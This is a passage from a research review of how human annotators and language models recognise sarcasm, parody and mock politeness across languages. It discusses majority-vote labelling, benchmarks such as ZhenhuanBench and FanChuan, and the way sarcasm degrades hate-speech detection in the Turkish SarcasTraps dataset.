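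The drop was clearest for labels such as "not sarcastic" and "non-offensive". Keleg and colleagues suggest that annotators have to understand a whole sentence to rule something out, while a single familiar word can be enough to choose the opposite label. For example, all annotators can recognize an insult in standard Arabic and label the sentence offensive, even if they don't understand the rest. The same shortcut could mislead them about mock deference. An annotator who understands only the "thank you" in a dialect complaint could confidently label it positive, and others might agree for the same reason. This is an inference, since none of these datasets separates mock thanks from other texts.

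### How a majority vote loses the informed answer

Suppose a villager writes the candlelight post in a regional dialect during a winter of power cuts. Five annotators judge whether it is ironic. Two come from the region, know about the power cuts, and choose "ironic". The other three recognise the words of thanks and choose "not ironic". The majority label is "not ironic", and anyone who downloads a dataset with only majority labels can't tell this post from one that all five annotators labelled "not ironic".

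A majority vote would label the post an ordinary compliment, but a dataset that keeps the individual labels still shows that two-fifths of the annotators found it ironic. With locals and outsiders as the two groups, agreement is 1 within each group and (2 × 0.4 − 1)² = 0.04 overall, so the P-index is 0.96, close to the maximum.

Hiring more annotators from the same pool makes this worse. If 40% of the pool know about the power cuts and always answer correctly, while the rest always take the post literally, a random panel of five has an informed majority about 32% of the time, and a panel of 11 about 25%. Eleven native speakers labelled each tweet in *Sarcasm Detection and Quantification in Arabic Tweets* (2021), which includes some tweets about politics. The dataset records how many chose "sarcastic" as the tweet's level of sarcasm, which is better than keeping only the majority label, but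 a score of four out of 11 doesn't show whether those four understood the tweet and the others missed the sarcasm.

Majority voting works well when annotators make independent mistakes and are right more often than wrong. This is probably why the majority did better than individual readers in both English and Arabic. It fails on posts that most annotators misunderstand for the same reason. Mock deference whose meaning depends on local politics is a likely example.

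### Better-matched annotators or more labels

One response to this problem is to treat disagreement as error and find people better placed to judge. Abu Farha and colleagues recommend having writers label their own texts when intention matters, because sarcasm is deliberate. Abu Farha and Magdy accept labels from other readers but want them to be native speakers of each dialect. Keleg and colleagues would reserve native speakers for strongly dialectal texts, since most Arabic speakers can judge the rest.

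Perspectivists propose keeping the disagreement among annotators. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) argue that majority voting can hide minority views and fails when non-experts outnumber experts. On this view, an annotator who disagrees with the majority may be reporting a legitimate reading.

The right response depends on what the label is for. If an analyst wants to know whether the villager supports the leader, the villager's intention determines the correct label, and three of the five annotators were wrong. If a platform wants to know how the public will take the post, all five labels are evidence. Oprea and Magdy similarly consider the author's intention important for studying opinions and the audience's interpretations important for detecting hate speech.

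For mock deference, the case for matching annotators to the material seems stronger when outsiders read a remark literally because they lack a fact that a local could supply, such as the power cuts. It is less convincing for Soviet stiob, where even the performer may have had no definite position. Some disagreement also comes from annotators' inconsistency rather than from differences in knowledge or perspective. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time across four tasks.

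Matching annotators to texts by country or dialect is difficult. Casola and colleagues could not find enough annotators from five Arab countries, and both software and people often misidentify dialects. In Abu Farha and Magdy's study, Levantine speakers identified Levantine texts correctly in only 29% of their judgements, and more often labelled them Gulf Arabic. Joshi and colleagues tried to predict from the text alone when Indian and American labels would differ, which would help to decide which texts need a local annotator. Their predictor scored 0.56 for tweets and 0.59 for forum posts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Getting writers to label their own mock deference is even harder, because they rely on being able to deny the sarcasm.

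A dataset can keep every label and still use matching. Later researchers can then regroup the annotators, but only by what the dataset records. MultiPICo records age, nationality and employment status, none of which shows whether someone follows a country's politics. Two annotators of the same age from the same town could still differ in whether they had heard of the power cuts. Xu and Jurgens likewise warn against assuming that an individual will judge as their demographic group does.

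### Models that predict disagreement

Perspectivist methods have had some success when researchers train a separate model on each group's labels. For *EPIC*, Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues (2023) collected irony labels for five regional varieties of English from annotators in the five corresponding countries. Models trained on a single group's labels differed greatly from one another and were generally more confident than models that ignored the groups.

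Describing a group to a model is less reliable. Casola and colleagues told PolyLM, an open multilingual model, to answer as a person with a given trait, or showed it examples labelled by people with that trait. For German, the examples raised the model's F1 on women's majority labels from 0.364 to 0.414. For English, the examples lowered the score from 0.408 to 0.380, and the description alone lowered it to 0.352. For Arabic, the model almost never predicted irony under any prompt.

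Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues organised the broadest recent test, a competition for systems that learn from disagreement among annotators (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025). Fifteen teams submitted predictions on up to four datasets, including MultiPICo and a collection of English sarcasm. In the soft-label task, systems predicted the distribution of labels for each text, such as 40% "ironic" and 60% "not ironic". In the perspectivist task, they predicted each annotator's label for the text.

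The winning system, Opt-ICL, used a large language model already trained on more than 40 datasets with high disagreement. Its developers trained it further on each competition dataset and filled its prompt with as many of the annotator's earlier labels as would fit. On MultiPICo's soft-label task, its average distance from the true distribution was 0.422, compared with 0.518 for a baseline that predicted the most frequent distribution for every text. This distance sums the errors for both labels, so Opt-ICL's estimate of the share of annotators who found a reply ironic was off by about 21 percentage points on average, and the baseline's by about 26.

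Predicting individual annotators' labels was harder. On MultiPICo, Opt-ICL got 71.1% of them right, compared with 68.4% for a baseline that always gives the most frequent label. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators may be the reason. The approach worked better on the English sarcasm collection, where people rated texts from 1 to 6 and Opt-ICL reduced the baseline's error by about a third.

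Annotators' earlier labels helped Opt-ICL much more than their demographics, which had a negligible effect. Another team found that nationality and ethnicity improved its smaller model. But on MultiPICo, the two best systems in each task either used no demographic information or gained only slightly from it. This fits Casola and colleagues' earlier finding of modest differences between groups.

Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test whether a system can predict a new annotator's judgement. This is a serious gap for mock deference, because the two locals who understand the candlelight post may never have labelled anything before, and a system trained on the other three annotators' labels would have little basis for predicting the locals' answers.

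An alternative is to collect more human ratings where models do worst. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, had GPT-5.2 rate how polite English statements were and estimated its errors for annotators of different ages. They then collected more human ratings from the age groups for which it was least accurate. For people aged 50 and over, the average error in the estimated rating was 11.2 percentage points, compared with 13.6 when they sampled people at random. Across all age groups, the error was slightly higher than with random sampling, at 7.1 points instead of 6.4. Researchers could in principle use the method to collect more ratings from people who know a dialect or a political dispute, but someone would first have to record who those people are.

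## Tests of whether models recognise mock politeness and sarcasm

The best language models can usually distinguish mock politeness from sincere politeness in a famous Chinese court drama. They are worse at describing how each listener interprets a remark. Models from around 2024 did badly on real social media comments. Most non-English tests are in Chinese, with smaller ones in Hindi-English and Tamil. Very little of the test material is mock deference towards a politician.

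### ZhenhuanBench

ZhenhuanBench, which Kang and colleagues published in October 2026, contains 1,592 questions about *Empresses in the Palace*, the drama in which a consort congratulates a pregnant rival whom the Emperor has scarcely visited. The researchers relied on one well-informed commentator, who explains the series line by line in online videos, rather than on a vote among several annotators. They transcribed 47 hours of the videos and matched 1,506 passages to lines in the screenplay. An LLM then turned each passage into a record of what the speaker was really doing, whether the emotion matched the words, how each listener took the line, and which rhetorical device the speaker used.

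This avoids the problem of an uninformed majority, but it makes the gold labels largely one person's interpretation. For about two-thirds of the questions, Kang and colleagues found a supporting passage in an English-language podcast or the original novel. A second pass flagged 292 of the 1,506 records, most often because the LLM had summarised the plot instead of stating the speaker's intent, and the researchers repaired 269 of them.

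The consort says, in translation, "Sister Fucha is truly blessed, with child in just a handful of days." A line like this can supply questions for four tasks. The table shows the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came first overall, and Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Task | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3-8B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Choose what the speaker is really doing | 73.2% | 41.4% | 25% |
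| One listener | Choose what a named listener privately concludes | 79.6% | 34.2% | 25% |
| All listeners | Describe every listener's reaction in free text | 58.4% | 26.9% | n/a |
| Politeness | Choose genuine politeness, mock politeness or open impoliteness | 89.6% | 32.1% | 33% |

The correct intent for the congratulation is casting doubt on whose child it is, and the correct category is mock politeness. In a correct description of the reactions, the Empress catches the insult while a less astute consort hears a compliment. An LLM judge gives the description of each listener's reaction 0, 1 or 2 points. If these were the only two listeners, a model that described the Empress's reaction correctly but described the other consort as offended too would get 2 points and 0 points, a score of 2/4, or 50%.

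Kang and colleagues tested 34 models, including one they had trained. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.5% overall, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 72.3%, and GPT-4o, a much older model, 49.3%. On the free-text task, a second LLM judge ranked the models in almost the same order as the first.

The gap between 89.6% for politeness and 58.4% for reactions is partly due to the format. GPT-6 Astra scored 79.6% when it only had to choose one listener's conclusion from four options, so it can often judge what a listener thinks. In free text, it has no options to choose from and has to be right about everyone in the room. The politeness score may also overstate what the models understand. In a drama about scheming rivals, a warm compliment is suspicious in itself, and a model could label it mock polite without knowing what the insult was.

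There is some evidence that models understand lines only in part. Kang and colleagues looked at 156 lines with at least two multiple-choice questions each. Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, answered an average of 65.5% of the questions on each line correctly, but answered every question correctly for only 42.9% of the lines. The second figure is about what one would expect if its answers to two questions on the same line were independent (0.655 × 0.655 = 0.43). The two figures would be close together if the model had understood some lines fully and others not at all.

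Kang and colleagues report no human scores, so it is hard to know how much of the shortfall comes from questions that attentive viewers would also disagree on.

### Renaming the characters

Models might do well on ZhenhuanBench because they already know the story. The drama is based on a popular novel, and the videos behind the gold labels have had 32.8 million plays. To test this, Kang and colleagues made two versions of 508 multiple-choice questions, each with a different set of new names for the characters but the same ranks, relationships and dialogue.

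The accuracy of Qwen3.8-Max, a large Alibaba model, fell from 67.9% to an average of 58.2%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 61.8% to 58.3%, and two smaller Qwen models also lost nearly four points each. This suggests that some of Qwen3.8-Max's answers came from training data about familiar characters rather than from the scene. For example, if the training data portrays a consort as a schemer, a model can predict that her compliments are insincere.

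The drop may understate the role of memory, because a model could still recognise a famous scene from its dialogue. But 58.2% is more than twice what guessing would give, so name recognition is far from the whole explanation. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3.7 Flash, so it is unclear how much the top scores depend on the names.

Something similar could happen with politicians. A model's training data probably contains a lot of mockery of Donald Trump, and the model might treat exaggerated praise of him as possible sarcasm for that reason alone. A small-town mayor is more like a renamed character, since the model has only the words and any context provided with them.

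### The Mask of Civility

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested six models on a simpler version of the same problem. The models had to classify the 100 Chinese dialogues in their dataset, *The Mask of Civility*, as true politeness, impoliteness or mock politeness. With no examples or definitions in the prompt, accuracy ranged from 0.72 for Qwen-Max to 0.86 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and ByteDance's Doubao. GPT-5.1 scored 0.81.

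These scores are higher than most models' scores on the politeness task in ZhenhuanBench, where GPT-5 scored 59.4%. The versions differ, but the dialogues here were probably easier too. About 40 of the 100 are simulated, and an LLM wrote the published examples of simulated dialogue. In one of them, a diner tells a latecomer that such a busy man's presence is a great mark of respect to the barbecue restaurant. This is a textbook case of mock deference, and an LLM may recognise sarcasm more easily when another LLM wrote it.

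The labels on some of the authentic examples are debatable. In one that Zhang and colleagues label mock polite, an interviewer asks an actor whether he would play an ugly character. The actor laughs and says of course, but he might have meant it.

With 100 items, an accuracy of 0.80 has a margin of error of about eight points, so the ranking of the models is not very informative. Zhang and colleagues report that Kimi mistook mock politeness for politeness in 8–10% of its judgements when the prompt had no definitions. If these are percentages of all 100 dialogues, which seems likely from the other figures, this mistake made up about half of the 18 errors that Kimi made without examples.

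### Feigned support on social media

*FanChuan* (2025), named after a Chinese term for posing as someone on the opposite side, is a benchmark of 21,210 real comments from seven sources, four in Chinese and three in English. Native speakers labelled each comment as parody or not, and as supporting, opposing or neutral.

One dispute concerned a vocational school student who did remarkably well in Alibaba's mathematics competition. Some people who suspected her of cheating posed as her supporters. One praised her strength and Alibaba's vision, and asked the company to make an exception and admit her to its research academy. The researchers showed four models this comment along with the topic. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 recognised the parody, while Qwen2.5 and Claude 3.5 took the praise as sincere.

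The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for five LLMs. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the scores are better evidence of how difficult the material is than of how well current models perform. The third column, calculated from the published counts, gives the score for labelling every comment as parody.

| Topic | Share of parody | F1 if everything counts as parody | F1 of the LLMs |
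|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition (Chinese) | 5.9% | 11 | 13–16 |
| Bride prices (Chinese) | 4.7% | 9 | 11–14 |
| A gadget to make people drink water (Chinese) | 3.1% | 6 | 8–9 |
| A video game final (Chinese) | 6.1% | 12 | 16–20 |
| Campus life (English) | 7.4% | 14 | 29–41 |
| Trump supporter in a TikTok debate (English) | 5.9% | 11 | 28–40 |
| Trump on Reddit (English) | 12.3% | 22 | 33–37 |

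The LLMs scored between 8 and 20 on the Chinese topics, barely better than labelling everything as parody, and between 28 and 40 on the English posts about Trump. This comparison doesn't establish that they understood English parody better.

One reason is that F1 depends on how common parody is. A model that recognises 60% of parody and wrongly flags 20% of sincere comments would have an F1 of about 15 if 3.1% of comments are parody, as with the drinking gadget. With the same error rates, its F1 would be about 40 if 12.3% are parody, as on Reddit.

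The share of parody can't be the only reason for the difference in scores, because it was 5.9% for both the mathematics competition and the TikTok debate, and the LLMs scored about twice as high on the debate. But the two also differ in both topic and language. The models' training data probably included far more text about Trump than about one student's exam results. In the main test the models received only the comment, without the topic, and an imitation of Trump's way of talking contains a clue that is missing from bland praise for a student. No topic appears in both languages, so the effect of Chinese can't be separated from the effect of obscure subject matter.

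A better comparison would keep the content and change only the style. *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (2026) comes closer by testing models on material in a formal style and in *yinyang*, an ironic style. The models' error rate in a classification task was 12.7 to 14.1 points higher in the ironic style. The error rate itself is uncertain because people often disagreed about the ironic versions. On a sample of 34 ironic items, it was 28.3% by the researchers' labels but 52.4% by majority vote.

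Models also struggle with English sarcasm. In the English scenarios of Chun and colleagues, annotators agreed more about sarcasm than about any other kind of indirect remark, but seven models' average accuracy was lowest on it, at 15.2%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. But the task was to choose the speaker's emotion from a list of eight, so a model could recognise the sarcasm and still be marked wrong for choosing anger instead of sadness. Replies in the wrong format also counted as errors.

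### Right label, wrong explanation

A model can label a comment correctly while misunderstanding it. One comment in *FanChuan* praised the drinking gadget as a clever idea and repeated the word for "idea", *gousi*, which sounds like the Chinese for "dog shit". All four models tested labelled the comment as parody, but their explanations cited the repetition and exaggerated tone and missed the pun.

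Models that rely on tone can also mistake sincere criticism for parody. A gaming fan called one player trash and said another would never compare with a rival star. The fan meant it, but three of the four models took the harsh language as a sign of parody. A model that made this mistake with political speech would treat sincere anger as a joke.

Parody also made it harder for models to judge which side a commenter was on. When the LLMs classified comments as supporting, opposing or neutral, their average F1 was 12 to 16 points lower on parody than on other comments. GPT-4o dropped from 42.3 to 26.8. Simpler classifiers trained on part of the data dropped by only five to seven points and scored higher than all five LLMs on parody. The researchers suspect that the LLMs' training data didn't cover these recent disputes, whereas the classifiers were trained on examples from them.

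*You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026) tests this kind of understanding on a larger scale, with 4,735 human-checked items from Chinese social media. Its case studies include models that detected the irony or playfulness but misidentified the target or the writer's stance. In the candlelight post, such a model might detect the sarcasm but identify the villagers as its target, and an analyst counting opponents of the leader would then misclassify the post.

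### Sarcasm in mixed Hindi and English

Code-switching adds another difficulty, since a sarcastic sentence may combine the grammar of one language with words from another. Majumder and Sen (2026), in *Small Wins Big*, tested sarcasm detection in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. They took headlines from *The Onion*, a satirical American newspaper, and HuffPost, an ordinary news site, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate them into Hinglish. The test set had 2,344 headlines, half of them satirical.

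Four open-weight LLMs (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 3 and Phi 4) scored between 49.5% and 60.4% on the Hinglish headlines without examples, where guessing gives 50%. All four did better on the English versions, scoring between 60.8% and 69.5%. This is a cleaner language comparison than the one in *FanChuan*, because the headlines are the same in both languages.

Phi 4, the best of the four models when the prompt contained no examples, recognised 1,103 of the 1,172 satirical headlines but also labelled 860 of the 1,172 ordinary ones sarcastic. It therefore mainly erred by over-detecting sarcasm rather than by reading it literally. With a few examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 made the opposite error and missed 698 of the satirical headlines.

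DistilBERT, a much smaller and older model, reached 83.9% after training on 18,760 English headlines and 2,342 Hinglish ones. It reached 64.5% when more English headlines replaced the Hinglish ones. A modest amount of Hinglish data therefore made a large difference, at least on this test.

The trained classifier may not have learned much about sarcasm, because all the satire came from one outlet and all the sincere headlines from another. It could have learned to recognise the house style of *The Onion* instead. The LLMs could not learn this shortcut when they were given no examples. Annotators judged about 15% of a sample of the translations unsatisfactory. The translated headlines also still concerned American life, with references that would be odd in ordinary Hinglish.

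DistilBERT misclassified one headline about 300 million people in India being without electricity after the restoration of the power grid. The joke is that this many people there lack electricity even when the grid is working. The wording is not exaggerated, and read literally, the headline is a slightly confusing news item.

### More context and more reasoning

Background information helps some models, but several did worse with more of it. In *FanChuan*, adding the topic and the comment being replied to raised GPT-4o's average F1 from 24.0 to 28.5 but lowered Qwen2.5's from 20.6 to 18.0. Context generally improved detection in the dispute about the mathematics competition and worsened it in the TikTok debate about Trump.

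Kang and colleagues found similar differences. Providing the full scene instead of the dialogue alone raised the accuracy of Gemma-4-31B, a mid-sized Google model, from 62.0% to 65.7%, but lowered that of the untrained Qwen3-8B from 44.0% to 40.7%. Perhaps the smaller model couldn't pick out the relevant facts from a longer text. On a separate Chinese sarcasm test, every version of Qwen3-8B did better when the researchers removed the topic.

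An excerpt of the expert's commentary improved accuracy the most, raising Gemma's to 85.2%. The commentary explains what the line means, so this is hardly a fair test of recognition, but it does suggest that most of Gemma's errors came from failing to interpret the line rather than from trouble with the question format. Sound and pictures added little. Video frames from the right scene helped no more than frames from another scene, and a recording of the line raised one model's accuracy by about three points but did not change another's.

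Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, divided the problem into steps. One LLM scores how positive the literal words are, from −1 to 1. A second imagines a situation in which someone might say them, and a third scores how positively people would normally view that situation. The basic rule is that a text *u* is sarcastic if

sgn(M(u)) ≠ sgn(E(C(u)))

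where M is the literal score, C is the imagined situation, E is the normal view of it, and sgn gives the sign of a score, with values very close to zero counting as neutral. Another LLM estimates whether the speaker intends sarcasm, and a simple statistical model combines the results. Inoshita and Mizuno report that this outperformed earlier methods on English benchmarks.

For the candlelight post, M is positive because the author thanks the leader. If C is a winter of power cuts, E is negative and the signs differ, so the rule gives the right answer. But the system has to infer C from the post alone. If it infers a lantern festival, both signs are positive and it misreads the complaint as sincere thanks. Separating the steps makes this error easier to find, but the system still needs information about the power cuts to correct it.

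Longer reasoning has helped some recent models but not others. On ZhenhuanBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro improved from 58.4% with reasoning switched off to 68.4% at the maximum setting. Qwen3.8-Max did about equally well with and without reasoning, and a smaller Qwen model did best at the lowest setting. In earlier tests, the reasoning models in *FanChuan* did worse on average than the ordinary ones, and Chun and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy only from 20.0% to 20.2%.

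### Why a definition helped in one study and hurt in another

Zhang and colleagues added definitions of all three categories, including mock politeness, to their prompt. Compared with the plain prompt, accuracy rose for three models, fell for two and stayed the same for one. Qwen-Max gained the most, rising seven points from a low base. Doubao had the next largest gain and reached 0.91, the highest score in the study. GPT-5.1 fell from 0.81 to 0.78, a difference of only three dialogues in a test set of 100.

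Prompts that combined definitions with one example of each category worked better. Five of the six models scored higher than they did with the plain prompt, and the sixth scored the same. Examples without definitions could lower accuracy, and GPT-5.1's fell to 0.70.

When Kang and colleagues gave three models a definition, scores fell by 4.6 points for Gemma, 11.5 for the untrained Qwen3-8B, and 15.8 for the model they had trained themselves.

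The two studies used different definitions and questions, which may explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues defined the categories that the models had to choose between. Kang and colleagues defined only mock politeness, although most of their questions were about a speaker's intent or a listener's thoughts. Their definition also included the claim that listeners usually understand the attack but cannot expose it. A model that followed this definition would wrongly predict that everyone in the hall understands the insult in the pregnancy scene, when one consort misses it.

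A prompt that explains mock deference is worth testing when moderating or analysing political posts, but there is no good reason to assume it will help. A definition that stresses hidden hostility could also make a model more likely to label sincere thanks as hostile.

### Training on an expert's explanations

Kang and colleagues obtained a larger improvement by training Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters. They first trained it on 338 worked explanations that a program had assembled from the expert annotations. Each explanation lists the evidence in the scene, compares the words with the emotion, identifies which listeners understood, and gives the speaker's intent and the answer. This training raised the model's accuracy on the public multiple-choice questions from 36.8% to 52.3%.

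The next stage was reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. The model wrote six answers to each question, and a program scored them:

reward = A + 0.3M + 0.3L − 0.5F

Each answer was scored on whether it was correct, whether the model correctly classified the mismatch between words and emotion, what fraction of listeners it judged correctly, and whether the output had the wrong format. Training favoured answers that scored above the average for their question. It needed no reward model because the program could check everything against the expert's annotations. One round of training raised accuracy to 55.7%.

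Further rounds brought smaller and smaller gains. The researchers therefore looked for questions that the model got wrong but could sometimes answer correctly, and gave it more practice on the explanations for those questions. Such questions are hard to identify because of lucky guesses. With four options, 16 random guesses will include at least one correct answer about 99% of the time (1 − 0.75^16).

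To correct for this, they had the model answer each question 16 times and subtracted the success rate expected from guessing. Five correct answers out of 16 on a four-option question give 0.3125 − 0.25 = 0.0625, just above their threshold of 0.06. If the model's standard answer was wrong but its repeated attempts passed the threshold, the explanation counted four times in the next round of training. It counted twice if more than half of the attempts were correct, since the model then needed less training on that question. Repeating the cycle brought accuracy to 67.0%, about level with Kimi-K2.6 but well below Gemini 3.7 Flash's 79.0%.

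The expert's interpretations mattered. In the first stage, shuffling the content of the explanations reduced the gain on a hidden set of questions from 25.5 points to 2.8. Explanations from the expert annotations also worked better than those Kimi-K2.6 wrote for the same questions. The trained model kept its accuracy when the characters' names changed, unlike Qwen3.8-Max.

But it learned a fairly narrow skill. Its score for describing listeners' reactions barely moved, from 26.9% to 27.4%. On hidden questions from episodes outside the training data, it scored 74.5% with the prompt format used in training but only 59.3% with the ordinary prompt. It made small gains in tests on other material. Its F1 on English texts that their writers had labelled sarcastic rose from 28.1 to 31.4.

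Training may also have made the model overpredict hidden meanings. After the first stage, it classified 42 of 71 lines with a partial mismatch between words and emotion as completely inverted. This may be a small mistake in a court drama, but in political speech the same error could misclassify mixed feelings about a leader as disguised contempt.

### From drama and banter to political speech

Court drama has some of the features that make mock deference hard to recognise. The characters differ in rank and attack each other with compliments, and the polite wording makes it awkward for the target to object. A model that can't follow the pregnancy scene, even with the whole scene in its prompt, is unlikely to interpret a deniable compliment to a president correctly.

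Success on these tests is harder to generalise to political posts. A screenwriter gives the audience what it needs to understand an insult, and the commentator then explains it. Someone writing a political post may rely on last week's news or a local scandal that no model has encountered, and may want some readers to miss the point. The consort also attacks a rival, whereas mock deference is aimed at the powerful. In Chun and colleagues' scenarios, only 22 of 300 speakers address someone with power over them. Even the posts about Trump in *FanChuan* include mock praise for an ordinary supporter who had lost a debate.

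Tests also contain far more mock politeness than a platform would normally see. *FanChuan* kept only posts where more than 3% of sampled comments were parody. If only one comment in 200 were parody, the hypothetical model from earlier, which recognises 60% of parody and wrongly flags 20% of sincere comments, would be right about only 1.5% of the comments it flagged.

Tests on real political speech in languages other than English are rare, and the best available example is weak. In *Multiclass Sentiment Analysis for Identifying Political Viewpoints*, Bade, Kolesnikova and colleagues (2026) sorted Tamil political tweets into seven categories, including "sarcastic", "positive" and "negative". Of 70 sarcastic tweets, one of their two classifiers labelled 38 positive and only six sarcastic, while the other labelled 37 positive and only five sarcastic. At first sight, this is direct evidence that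 the classifiers treated sarcastic political speech as literal.

But both classifiers labelled more than half of all the tweets positive, including 56 of the 106 negative ones. Sarcastic tweets were no more likely than the rest to be labelled positive. One classifier relied on word statistics and the other on a version of BERT built for English. Bade and colleagues had also removed the emojis and punctuation, which can be clues to sarcasm. The classifiers apparently defaulted to positive when a tweet was hard to classify, so their errors on the sarcastic ones may have had little to do with sarcasm.

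## Tests of hate speech and toxicity classifiers on sarcastic text

A model can recognise sarcasm and still be wrong about whether a post is hateful. The most direct test of this outside English is *SarcasTraps*, which Metin and Keküllüoğlu published in October 2026. It contains 479 entries from a Turkish forum, each labelled separately for hate speech and sarcasm. On the sarcastic entries, classifiers trained on Turkish hate speech missed most of the hate. LLMs caught most of it but also flagged more than half of the harmless sarcasm.

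### A Turkish test set with two labels

The entries come from Ekşi Sözlük ("Sour Dictionary"), a large discussion site where users post short entries under shared titles. Metin and Keküllüoğlu searched for titles about Greeks, Jews and Israelis, and immigrants and refugees, and examined those whose wording made hostility likely. For example, they would skip a title about Syrian cuisine but might examine one about an influx of Syrians.

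Three native speakers, including Metin and Keküllüoğlu, labelled every entry independently. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.755 for hate speech and 0.659 for sarcasm, compared with 0.23 for sarcasm in the English forum posts from 2017. All three annotators knew the site and the aims of the project, which probably helped them agree. They then discussed their disagreements and settled the last five by majority vote. The dataset contains only the final labels, so users can't check whether models tend to fail on the entries the annotators disagreed on.

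The annotators judged sarcastic entries by their intended meaning, so friendly wording could still count as hateful. One entry, translated here, appeared under the title "The invasion of Caddebostan Beach by Syrians". The writer calls the Syrians "our brothers", says the war has tired them out, and asks, "shouldn't they enjoy the beach a little bit?" Taken literally, this defends the refugees, but the writer presumably meant that people who can enjoy a day at the beach are not real refugees. The annotators labelled the entry both sarcastic and hateful.

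Another title asked whether the Freemasons or the Jews rule the world, and someone replied that minibus and taxi drivers do. The annotators labelled the reply sarcastic but harmless.

The final set has 154 hateful and 124 harmless entries that are literal, and 94 hateful and 107 harmless entries that are sarcastic.

### Missed hate and false alarms

Metin and Keküllüoğlu trained the Turkish language model BERTurk and the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa as hate speech classifiers. They trained each on two existing Turkish datasets, Mayda and SU-HS, and repeated the training five times with different random seeds. They also prompted GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B without giving them any examples.

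The table shows how often each model flagged an entry as hateful. The figures for harmless entries are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Model | Hateful literal entries flagged | Hateful sarcastic entries flagged | Harmless literal entries flagged | Harmless sarcastic entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk, trained on SU-HS | 79% | 37% | 15% | 14% |
| BERTurk, trained on Mayda | 82% | 40% | 20% | 23% |
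| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on SU-HS | 68% | 29% | 9% | 9% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on Mayda | 66% | 32% | 14% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 82% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 76% | 42% | 60% |

The trained classifiers' recall was 0.655 to 0.818 on literal hate but 0.294 to 0.404 on sarcastic hate. Unfamiliarity with the forum does not explain this drop well, because the classifiers did reasonably well on the forum's literal entries. The two classifiers trained on SU-HS even had a higher F1 on those entries than on SU-HS's own test data.

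All four combinations of model and training data missed the same 41 of the 94 hateful sarcastic entries, and all 20 trained classifiers missed 23 of those. Recurring causes included mock praise, apparent approval and implied threats. These errors resemble literal readings, in which friendly wording hides hostility to a group.

GPT-4.1 made the opposite error more often, flagging harmless entries as hateful. Its recall of 0.819 on the sarcastic entries means it caught about 77 of the 94 hateful ones. With a precision of 0.566, it must have flagged about 77/0.566 = 136 entries in total, including 59 of the 107 harmless ones (55%). The same calculation for the literal entries gives 32 false alarms out of 124 (26%). The numbers are small, but the difference is well beyond what chance would normally produce.

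Precision alone is slightly misleading here. GPT-4.1's precision fell from 0.826 on literal entries to 0.566 on sarcastic ones, but it would have fallen to about 0.74 even if the model had flagged only 26% of the harmless sarcasm, because the sarcastic entries included a smaller share of hate and GPT-4.1 caught less of it. The effect is clearer for BERTurk trained on SU-HS, whose precision fell from 0.871 to 0.692 although its false-alarm rate barely changed.

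The classifiers trained on Mayda flagged more harmless sarcasm than those trained on SU-HS. This may be because Metin and Keküllüoğlu left Mayda's third category, "offensive", out of the training data. That category covered text that was offensive but not hateful, and a classifier trained on few rude but harmless posts might well treat rudeness as hate.

### A shared weakness behind the two errors

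Trained classifiers and LLMs erred in different directions, but sarcasm made both much worse at telling hateful entries from harmless ones. On literal entries, GPT-4.1 flagged 99% of the hateful ones and 26% of the harmless ones, a gap of 73 percentage points. On sarcastic entries, its gap fell to 27 points, and no other model had a gap above 23 points on those entries.

The models differed mainly in how often they flagged entries. GPT-4.1 flagged about two-thirds of both the literal and the sarcastic entries. BERTurk trained on SU-HS flagged half of the literal entries but only a quarter of the sarcastic ones. Their accuracy on sarcastic entries was nearly identical, at 62% and 63%. If GPT-4.1 flagged fewer entries, it would raise fewer false alarms but would probably also miss more hate speech.

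A crude rule that labels every sarcastic entry hateful gets an F1 of 0.637. GPT-4.1 and Llama scored close to that, at 0.670 and 0.620, while the trained classifiers scored between 0.390 and 0.483.

It isn't clear why the LLMs flagged so much harmless sarcasm. Metin and Keküllüoğlu found that many of the false alarms were sarcastic political comments and criticism, but they don't say how many. GPT-4.1 and Llama shared 46 false alarms on the 107 harmless entries. About 35 would be expected if their errors were unrelated, so something about these entries seems to mislead both models.

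The titles may explain part of the increase. Each input began with the title, so even the joke about minibus drivers came after a question about Jews ruling the world. But GPT-4.1 flagged only 26% of the harmless literal entries, which also had provocative titles. The titles therefore can't explain the whole increase unless those of the sarcastic entries tended to be more hostile.

Alternatively, the LLMs may have detected a negative attitude but assigned it to the wrong target. A writer who mocks the government's refugee policy is hostile to the government, but refugees are the group the post mentions. The models' justifications for their labels might show whether this happened.

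The prompt may also have put the LLMs at a disadvantage. It included a definition of hate speech but no mention of sarcasm and no instruction to work out the intended meaning first, as the annotators had to. Adding that instruction would be easy to test, but it might not help, since a definition of mock politeness lowered some models' scores on ZhenhuanBench.

*SarcasTraps* does not fully isolate the effect of sarcasm, because its sarcastic and literal entries are different posts. Sarcastic hate often contains no slurs, and literal hate without slurs is also hard to detect. A cleaner test would pair each sarcastic entry with a plain version of the same claim, as in *iSarcasm*, where people wrote plain versions of their own sarcastic tweets.

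### Why mockery of a leader shows up mainly as a false alarm

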